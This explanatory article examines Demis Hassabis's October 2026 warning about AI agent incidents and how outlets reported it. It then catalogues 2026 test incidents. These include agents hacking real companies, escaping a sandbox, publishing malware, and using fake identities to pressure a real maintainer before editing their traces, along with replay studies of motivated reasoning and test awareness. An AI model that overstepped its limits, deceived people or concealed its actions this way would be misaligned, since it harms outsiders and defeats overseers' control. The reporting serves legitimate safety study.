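# Demis Hassabis's October 2026 warning of serious AI agent incidents within one to two years

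## The speaker, the summit and the terms of the warning

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots". He argued that they had done little damage because the systems behind them were not yet very powerful. He said such incidents could become major over the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure those systems. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quotes the remark at length in English. The description of the incidents as "serious" comes from a Spanish-language story by the news agency AFP, which ABC Color published in Paraguay as *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026).

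### Hassabis and his change of post

Hassabis had been chief executive of DeepMind since its founding in 2010, according to Стецюк in *Деміс Гассабіс залишає посаду генерального директора Google DeepMind*. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He stepped down as chief executive ten weeks before the Dublin summit.

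The announcement came on 5 August 2026 in two staff notes published on Google's blog, one by Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and the other by Hassabis. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis explained that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and keep leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the laboratory and the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Hassabis told staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, felt "close at hand", and that he wanted time for the big picture.

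Google was under more strain that summer than the calm tone of the notes suggested. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June launch target, and that the company had lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, its two main American rivals. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on news of the reshuffle. Whatever the motives for the move, it is fairly clear that by October Hassabis was no longer responsible for Google's release schedule, though he still advised the people who were. Until August he had run one of the few laboratories that build the most capable models.

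He had also warned about AI before. The National (2023) reported that by June 2023 he had signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, and was advising the British government on AI. In July 2026, while still chief executive, he called AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), he was using his freedom from daily management to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models.

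Hassabis has voiced his concern publicly for more than three years, so he probably did not invent it for a conference audience. But he also had a proposal to promote, and a warning of trouble within a year or two helps promote it.

Gemini, made by Hassabis's employer, Google, hacked three other companies in May 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation by an outside firm. Google learned of the hacks at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Hassabis was chief executive on both dates. His warning in Dublin therefore covered a failure at his own company as well as at its rivals, which makes his account more credible but also makes it more awkward for him to advise others.

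### The Dublin summit

The International AI Summit took place at the Royal Dublin Society in Dublin. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment organised the one-day event as a flagship of the country's rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. It also opened a "European AI Innovation Month" that was to end in Brussels on 17 November. The theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", according to the presidency's page *International AI Summit*. The organisers projected up to 1,500 delegates. The department's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* listed executives from Qualcomm, Zalando, Stripe and the food company Kerry Group among the first speakers announced.

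The programme on the summit's website, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit*, listed three main themes: the use of AI across industries, the building of computing capacity, and "The AI Opportunity Ahead". Security was not among them, and governance was a supporting strand, described as "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage". AI agents, the subject of Hassabis's warning, were among the frontier developments to be showcased under the heading of opportunity.

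The mood was promotional. Liz Carolan, who attended for the website Tech Policy Press, describes an agenda full of industry executives and an exhibition floor with robots and smart glasses in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (2026). She writes that several attendees guessed the point was mostly national branding. Protesters outside complained of a lack of independent or critical voices. The organisers had added one trade union representative in the weeks before, after Irish lawmakers challenged the responsible minister. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, urged critics of the technology to focus on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026).

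Other speakers at the summit also raised concerns about AI. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the same audience that rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust. Hassabis asked for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. His warning differed more from the summit's programme than from the other speakers' remarks, although theirs, as reported, did not include a timeframe.

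Hassabis gave his warning at the October summit in Dublin, before the heads of the EU's governments met there on 13 November 2026 to discuss AI. The two events are easy to confuse because *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) also calls the November meeting a summit.

### Agents, sandboxes and warning shots

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, a terminal or email to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. In one evaluation, for example, Anthropic asked its model Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and Claude submitted a false tip through a police website. *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes this example and Hassabis's explanation of why agents matter. He said that the industry had entered the era of agents over the past year,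 and that a system that can act by itself is more useful because it can do more real work, but also has more potential for harm. An agent may finish a harmful action before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does damage only once a person acts on it.

Laboratories therefore test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep a model's actions away from real systems. Gemini's three hacks show how a sandbox can fail. In *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model found public information online and guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test". By Google's account, the test environment had a route to the internet and the model treated real sites as practice targets, but nothing in its behaviour amounted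 to a plan to escape.

A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but shows that a more capable system could do much more. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal evaluation had got past the controls on their internet access and into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They reached only a limited amount of non-public data. Calling an incident a warning shot involves a prediction, because the label is accurate only if a stronger system could do greater harm by the same route. That depends on whether anyone closes the route in the meantime.

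### Loss of control and misuse

The warning concerns two kinds of harm. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they do not promptly stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had such a case in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which makes the case a mild one under this definition. However, its investigators described some of the activity as sustained, and the hour excludes any time before discovery.

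Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Google said in May 2026 that it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's systems. This was misuse because the AI did what the group wanted.

Hassabis drew the same distinction at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, where he named two major risks, malicious users exploiting AI and humans losing control of it, according to Malay Mail (2026). In Dublin he spoke of hacking incidents by agents, and the year's well-known cases were mostly agents overstepping during tests. But his quoted words could also cover a criminal gang that uses an agent to attack a hospital. The distinction matters for prevention because tighter sandboxes do nothing against a gang that runs its own copy of a model. It also matters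 for judging the forecast, which is easier to fulfil if it covers both kinds of harm than if it covers only loss of control.

### What makes a forecast judgeable

People can check a forecast afterwards and learn from the result if it states an event, a time window with a closing date, any condition the forecast depends on, and a probability. The event must be described closely enough that two people who disagree now will later agree on whether it happened. For example, "If the wind stays in the west, there is a 70% chance of rain in Dublin before midnight" includes all four.

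Hassabis warned of serious AI agent incidents within one to two years, but both the time window and the condition he attached were loosely worded. He did not say what would count as a serious incident, and he gave no probability.

The event is the least clearly defined part of the forecast he gave. Hacking by agents had already happened several times, so the forecast concerns its scale. He did not say whether "major" refers to money, lives, the number of organisations affected or the failure of an essential service. The time window is clearer, although "the next couple years" leaves its end date uncertain by a year or more.

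Hassabis said that incidents could become major "if we don't do more work" on security, but this condition doesn't specify how much more. Some additional work is practically certain, so taken literally, the condition won't be met and the forecast won't apply. He presumably meant enough work, but then someone has to say beforehand how much is enough. Otherwise, two quiet years could be explained by the industry heeding him and a disaster by its failure to do so, and no outcome could count against him.

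A little notation helps to separate what he claimed from what most readers want to know. Write E for a serious incident within the window and S for an adequate strengthening of security. Hassabis spoke about P(E | not S), the probability of an incident given that security does not improve enough. A government or an insurer wants P(E), the probability all told, and the two are connected as follows:

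P(E) = P(E | not S) × P(not S) + P(E | S) × P(S)

As a made-up example, if the risk is 40% without better security and 10% with it, and the chances of getting better security are even, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 25%. Someone who takes the warning as an unconditional 40% overstates the danger by more than half. People can also accept everything Hassabis said and still disagree with him about the overall risk, because they may think better security is more likely than he does or doubt that it would help as much.

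He gave no figure for any of these terms. He said "could", which a person can honestly say whether they put the risk at 5% or 60%. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment systems would want to know which is closer to his estimate.

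## What Hassabis said and how the press reported the timeframe

The fullest English record of the warning is a two-sentence quotation that The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, published on the day Hassabis spoke. He called the hacking incidents "early warning shots for us that systems aren't that powerful yet" and concluded that "the incidents aren't that major". He then warned that if "we don't do more work" on securing the systems, such incidents could become major, "looking into next year and the next couple years". He specified that "we" meant the industry as a whole, individual companies and governments.

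The first sentence is slightly garbled, because a warning shot is normally a sign of danger and Hassabis made it a sign of weakness. People talk like that on stage, so a reporter probably recorded his words without tidying them, though an editor added "(hacking incidents)" near the start and "(major)" after "they could be". Hassabis said "major" once, about the incidents so far, and left his listeners to apply it to future ones.

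### Where the quotation comes from

No recording or transcript of Hassabis's remarks has been found, so their exact wording is unconfirmed. Reuters' English story and AFP's English and French versions have not been found either, so their contents must be inferred from outlets that translated or rewrote them.

The News International, 蕃新聞's *Google DeepMind執行長警告 AI 駭客攻擊是「早期警訊」籲速推國際監管* (2026), from Taiwan, and a Ukrainian report by Стецюк very likely all copied one Reuters text. The News International credits no news agency, but the other two credit Reuters. All three have the same quotation, with a bracketed reference to hacking at the same point in the sentence, and three newsrooms working in three languages are unlikely to have added that independently.

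Some of the copies are less careful than others. Стецюк also quotes Hassabis as saying that the situation could change quickly and become critical as early as next year or in the next few years. Nothing in the English quotation corresponds to "change quickly" or "critical". The closest match is in the opening paragraph of The News International's story, where the reporter wrote in her own words that the world "could soon encounter critical disruptions". The Ukrainian sentence may therefore be a journalist's paraphrase that was later put in quotation marks. 蕃新聞 still calls Hassabis chief executive, ten weeks after he gave up the post.

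The phrase "warning shots" can safely be attributed to Hassabis, since he had used it twice earlier that year. In May he told the news site Axios that Mythos, an Anthropic model that had caught businesses and governments unprepared, was "a good warning shot across the bow" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In July, again speaking to Axios, he applied the phrase to AI-driven cyber risks in general.

### "Major" or "serious"

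AFP's story reached more outlets than any other version, at least in Latin America. As published by the Costa Rican outlet CR Hoy in *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), it opens with the statement that AI agents could cause "incidentes graves" (serious incidents) within one or two years if companies and governments do not take appropriate measures to secure them. Only "incidentes graves" is in quotation marks. AFP's reporter paraphrased the rest, including the timeframe and the condition.

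Hassabis probably didn't say "serious incidents", although the quotation marks in AFP's opening line suggest he did. Further down, AFP reports his view that the incidents so far "no han sido graves" (have not been serious), which is clearly the remark that Reuters gives as "aren't that major". AFP's translator therefore used "grave" for "major" at least once, and presumably did the same in the opening line.

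An Italian version supports this. The news agency askanews quoted the same passage directly, and *Hassabis di Google* (2026), on the aggregator Zazoom, reproduces part of it. The Italian follows the English almost word for word: the systems are not yet so powerful, so the incidents are not so "gravi", but they could become so. A second translator thus also chose a form of "grave" for "major". This is the natural choice in both Italian and Spanish, because "maggiore" and "mayor" usually mean "larger" or "greater".

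*Laboratorija za istraživanje VI* (2026), an item from the Serbian broadcaster RTV, gives weak evidence of the French wording. It is based on a report in Le Figaro and closely matches AFP's story. The Serbian has "veće incidente" (bigger incidents), and "veliki" (big) in the headline. The French was probably "incidents majeurs", because a translator working from "incidents graves" would more likely have used the Serbian word for "serious". RTV also put the whole sentence about one to two years in quotation marks, as though Hassabis had spoken it, while AFP's Spanish text paraphrases it.

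A loose translation is the simpler explanation for AFP's wording, and "major" is the only adjective from Hassabis available in English. But AFP's reporter may have drawn on another moment in the same session, when Hassabis may have said "serious incidents". AFP quotes him as saying that the cases "son, en cierto modo, señales de alerta" (are, in a way, warning signs), and the English quotation contains no "in a way".

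The choice between "major" and "serious" affects how people read the forecast, because "major" is mostly about size, while "serious" can describe a small event with grave consequences for a few people. Nothing Hassabis said suggests that he had a legal category in mind, but a Spanish-speaking lawyer might suppose so, because "incidente grave" is also the term for a reportable incident in the Spanish text of the EU's AI Act.

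AFP also described the year's cases as a "loss of control" of autonomous agents, whereas Reuters used the phrase "hacking incidents" in its bracketed explanation. People who read only the AFP version will think the forecast is about agents that escape their operators. The Reuters wording can more easily include criminals who use agents as tools.

### The reports compared

Most outlets that carried AFP's text wrote their own headlines, captions and page descriptions, and the wording changed more there than in the articles. Spanish-language examples include Gestión's *La IA podría causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026) and Correo's *Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían causar incidentes graves* (2026), both from Peru, and La Nación's *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes*, from Costa Rica. In Argentina, Página 12's *Alertan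 que la IA podría generar “incidentes graves” en poco tiempo más* (2026) omitted the number of years. Jornal de Brasília's *IA pode provocar 'incidentes graves' em um ou dois anos* (2026) is a Portuguese example. By its time stamp, it appeared at 11:22 a.m. Dublin time, so Hassabis must have spoken before then.

The table gives the wording in English translation.

| Outlet | Verb | Adjective | Window | Condition |
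|---|---|---|---|---|
| The News International, 14 October, quotation | could be | major | next year and the next couple years | if "we" don't do more work on security |
| The News International, 14 October, opening | could encounter | critical | soon | unless security improves |
| The News International, 15 October | could arrive | bigger | within a year or two | if security doesn't catch up |
| CR Hoy, AFP text | could cause | serious | within one or two years | if companies and governments don't take appropriate measures |
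| Jornal de Brasília, headline | may cause | serious | in one or two years | none |
| Gestión, headline | could cause | serious | in one or two years | none |
| Correo, headline | could cause | serious | in two years | none |
| La Nación, photo caption | would cause ("causaría") | serious | in two years | if timely control measures are not applied |
| La Nación, page description | none | serious | in two years | if control is lost |
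| Página 12, headline | could generate | serious | before long | none |
| Zazoom, headline | none | serious | two years from now | if we don't step in |
| *Laboratorija za istraživanje VI*, text | could cause | bigger | within one to two years | if companies and states don't do what is necessary |
| 蕃新聞, opening | may occur | more serious | within one to two years | if the industry doesn't strengthen security |
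| 蕃新聞, later paragraph | may become | more severe | next year or the coming years | if industry, companies and governments don't strengthen security |
| 刘, text | may turn into | major | next year or the coming years | if companies, governments and others don't strengthen security |
| Стецюк, text | may happen | much more serious | as early as next year, or in the next few years | if companies and governments don't strengthen security |
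| Стецюк, headline | none | large-scale | as early as next year | none |

Most of the coverage kept Hassabis's "could." The clearest exception is La Nación's photo caption, which most naturally reads as saying that AI would cause serious incidents unless someone applied controls in time. Hassabis said only that it might. Spanish-language newspapers sometimes use a form like "causaría" (would cause) to mark a claim as unconfirmed, but the "if" clause that follows it here makes that reading less likely. La Nación's headline on the same page uses "podrían" (could).

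The page description on La Nación's site contains a less visible error. It makes the warning depend on whether people lose control of AI, while Hassabis made it depend on how much work they put into security. This change makes the warning close to a truism, since loss of control is one of the harms he was warning about.

Even the careful reports word the condition differently. Reuters has "more work", AFP has "appropriate measures", and in RTV's version companies and states must do what is necessary. AFP and RTV evidently took him to mean enough work rather than just some, although their wording is no easier to measure.

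The outlets disagreed most about the timeframe, largely because of the word "couple", which in English can mean exactly two or, loosely, a few. Askanews translated it as "due" (two), and AFP read it the same way, writing "one or two years". The Chinese and Ukrainian reports used words that mean "several". 蕃新聞 gave one to two years in its first paragraph and "the coming years" further down.

### The dates each wording implies

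Counted from 14 October 2026, the forecast window ends on quite different dates depending on which of these phrases is used. The last column of the next table shows how much that matters, assuming for illustration that a major incident has a 20% chance of happening in any twelve months.

| Wording | Last day of the window | Chance of an incident by then |
|---|---|---|
| within a year | 14 October 2027 | 20% |
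| next year | 31 December 2027 | 24% |
| within two years | 14 October 2028 | 36% |
| next year and the next couple years, counted as 2027 and 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 39% |
| next year and the next couple years, counted as 2027 and then two more | 31 December 2029 | 51% |
| the next few years | none | no figure possible |

The odds hardly change between October and December 2028, but they more than double between the shortest reading and the longest. Hassabis also argued that the danger grows as systems become more powerful, which would raise the yearly risk over time and make the later dates matter even more than a constant 20% suggests.

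The quotation best supports a window that closes at the end of 2028. "Next year", said in October, ordinarily means the coming calendar year, 2027. "The next couple years" then most naturally extends that to 2027 and 2028. It could instead mean two more years after 2027, but people who mean that usually say "the couple of years after". AFP's reporter and the second reporter at The News International both gave the window as one or two years, which fits the shorter reading and rules out 2029.

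Hassabis said the risk starts to become major next year and went straight on to a longer period, so his quoted words don't make October 2027 or the end of 2027 a deadline. His phrase "looking into" also suggests a rough time horizon, and he may not have had an end date in mind. December 2028 is therefore a reasonable date to hold him to, though he never named it.

The start of the window is not entirely clear. AFP's phrase "de aquí a uno o dos años" counts from the day of the speech, whereas the English quotation begins with next year. Taken literally, the English wording would have excluded a disaster caused by an agent in November 2026. Hardly anyone would have accepted that reading, because an early disaster would have supported Hassabis's reasoning about weak security. It therefore makes sense to count from 14 October 2026.

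Hassabis said that incidents *could be* major in this period. Read strictly, this dates when major incidents become possible. If systems became powerful enough in 2028 to do major damage but, by luck, did none until 2030, he could still fairly say he had been right. Most of the press treated the period as the time when the incidents themselves might happen. That reading is more useful to test because outsiders can observe an incident much more easily than a possibility.

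### What a reader of headlines would believe

A reader in Kyiv who saw only the headline Stetsiuk carried would believe that the head of Google DeepMind had warned of large-scale cyberattacks "with the help of AI" as early as next year. The headline narrows the timeframe to 2027 and omits the condition. It also changes the kind of harm, because an attack with the help of AI sounds like misuse by people, while the incidents Hassabis was discussing mostly involved agents that went beyond their instructions. If 2027 passed quietly, this reader would conclude on 1 January 2028 that Hassabis had been wrong, although the timeframe in the quotation would run for another twelve months.

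The same article ends with a report by Axios that other industry figures expect a serious emergency within 6 to 12 months. A hurried reader could easily attribute that estimate to Hassabis by mistake, since the headline is about a warning from the head of Google DeepMind.

Italian coverage gave a different impression. Zazoom reproduced a headline that attributes to Hassabis the words "Incidenti gravi fra 2 anni se non interveniamo" ("Serious incidents in 2 years if we don't intervene"). "Fra 2 anni" ordinarily means two years from now, so the headline seems to predict serious incidents around October 2028 and implies a calm period before then. It keeps the condition but drops "could", so it presents the incidents as a certain result of inaction. Askanews' text also presents him as joining other technology companies that want to slow AI development. In his quoted remarks in Dublin, he asked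 for more security work and did not mention slowing down.

In Peru, the headlines in Gestión and Correo both kept "could" but differed by a year on the earliest point at which incidents might occur. Neither headline included the condition, so a reader who misses it will mistake a conditional risk for the overall one. Both outlets could have included it, since they stated it in their page descriptions and AFP put it in its first sentence.

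Irish readers were nearest to the event, but they might not have learned from the headlines that Hassabis had made a forecast. The Irish Times used "early warning shots" in the line beneath one headline but gave no date. Its second report was headlined *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). In Uruguay, the headline of Zeballos Báez (2026), in *Señales de alerta*, mentions a warning about the risks of AI but gives no period. These headlines are vague, but they don't give readers a wrong date.

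## The incidents he called early warning shots

In the published reports of what he said in Dublin, Hassabis does not name a particular incident. He called "these" early warning shots, and reporters added the examples as background. The News International mentioned network hacks and a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model had sent to police. Стецюк mentioned the intrusion into Hugging Face and the same tip. CR Hoy, which carried AFP's text, referred to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. 刘 gave the longest list but wrongly attributed the fake identities from the British test described below to Anthropic's own July incidents.

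AFP's phrase "loss of control" is the closest thing to a description from Hassabis himself. Gemini's three hacks fit it as well as any incident involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, although AFP's reporter wrote only of escapes by other companies' models. The police tip fits less well because it involved no hacking. Checking his judgement that the incidents "aren't that major" therefore requires starting from everything that was public by 14 October.

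### The cases on record

The table lists the main cases. All of them happened during tests, and none in ordinary use.

| Model | Date | Setting | What the agent did | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | cybersecurity test, internet open by mistake | broke into third parties' systems | unauthorised access |
| Gemini | May 2026 | outside firm's cybersecurity test | hacked three companies | unauthorised access |
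| OpenAI agents | public in July | internal cybersecurity test | left a sealed sandbox and entered parts of Hugging Face | access to limited non-public data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | public on 30 July | cybersecurity test, internet open by mistake | attacked a real company in four runs | loss of user data in bulk, deletion of records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | public on 30 July | cybersecurity test, internet open by mistake | published a malicious software package | 15 systems installed it, and one leaked credentials |
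| Anthropic research model | public on 30 July | cybersecurity test, internet open by mistake | broke into third-party accounts, then stopped | unauthorised access |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | AISI test, internet open on purpose | took 19 unsanctioned actions | limited effects, no evidence of harm |
| Claude | public on 10 October | test on random web pages | sent police a false tip | none, because a spam filter stopped it |

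The full number is higher. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) also cites a notice by Meta about an outside firm's test of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, and two further notices by OpenAI about incidents involving RubyGems and DSEwiki. There may be other incidents that nobody has found or published. Anthropic missed one of its own cases at first, and Google knew about Gemini's hacks for weeks without announcing them.

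### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave a sealed sandbox. This is the only case in the table in which an agent is known to have broken through a barrier that was properly set up to contain it. AISI had switched internet access on, and someone at Anthropic's contractor had left it open. The word "escape", which AFP used for the year's incidents in general, therefore fits OpenAI's case but not most of the others.

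The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

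All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The same outside firm built all of these exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue, and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Opus 4.7 did the most obvious damage. It was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. When the agent couldn't reach its target, it looked on the internet and found the real company's website, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes. The agent downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows it had recognised the company as real but assumed the exercise covered it. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the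 number of users or records.

Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5, an agent that published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most software for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to get into a real security vendor's database. The agent had also tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, because it needed to pay for a phone number and had no money.

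The internal research model behaved better in the original run. It first spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was working on a replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped. But when Anthropic's researchers restarted it from earlier points in that run, it usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome was probably luck.

Anthropic changed its explanation of these cases. On 30 July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It regretted having used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The first public account of an incident usually comes from the company responsible and can be milder than the later one.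 Several of these accounts were only weeks old when Hassabis spoke.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case comes from AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models. To compare two simulated networks, it had seven models attack them in the 122 runs mentioned earlier. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

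The nine Mythos runs weren't independent, so 21% is a shaky estimate of how often the model would do this. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the platform where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort. An agent searched GitHub for projects related to the theme of its exercise and chose a small open-source tool whose maintainer, the person who approves changes, had no connection to AISI. It submitted a change containing malicious code, an attempt at a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent looked up the people behind the project, created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. It also sent messages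 and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

After somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

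The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public found it suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do nothing. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that some of the agents' actions had limited real-world effects.

AISI discovered the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. Nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, and AISI has admitted that doing so could have caught the behaviour sooner. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

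The test was partly to blame. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the filters, called cyber classifiers, that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, which gave the agents a stronger reason to try other means. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

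AISI stressed that the public doesn't get models in this configuration. Most people don't, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work, and iTnews notes that they get it without the classifiers that protect its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. One of the test's two unusual conditions, the missing filters, therefore also exists outside testing.

### What the replays found

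AISI published its analysis of the causes on 23 October, nine days after the Dublin speech. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI didn't know whether the agent understood its targets were real. The agent had called the people it was deceiving "personas", which suggested it took them for characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information would have prevented the attack.

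Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

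With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as attempts. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The attacks are hard to explain as an honest mistake, because information about the victim had almost no effect on the agent's conduct, while a direct prohibition had a large one.

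Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that a bot was running the project, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake world. It also argued that no responsible exercise would let an agent attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that allow a model to finish its task, though they had no access to details of the training.

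To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the team also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
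| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom of the table, both scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined to attack, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties that a more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack, at rates of 7% and 32%. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

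The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. If the newer models behaved better because of signs that they were being tested, they may behave differently on a real job, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people.

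The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still often attacked, even though they said, when asked, that a real person would suffer. Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models may be better at not starting an attack than they are at abandoning one or giving up on a task that can't be done properly. Whatever the explanation, the 1% figure is too reassuring on its own.

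Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's analysis and agrees with it on the basic facts, including the nine runs. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, with overreach and dishonesty. In September, it had said that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinated with other agents in the company's other four incidents, whereas agents did both in AISI's test.

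### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed the police tip on 10 October, four days before the summit, which is probably why so many reporters mentioned it. In Liu's account, the test instructions restricted some actions but did not forbid Claude from submitting forms. One of the pages it landed on was a Philadelphia police page for collecting information on unsolved murders. Claude submitted a message claiming it might know something about a case. The site's spam filter caught the message, and the police never acted on it.

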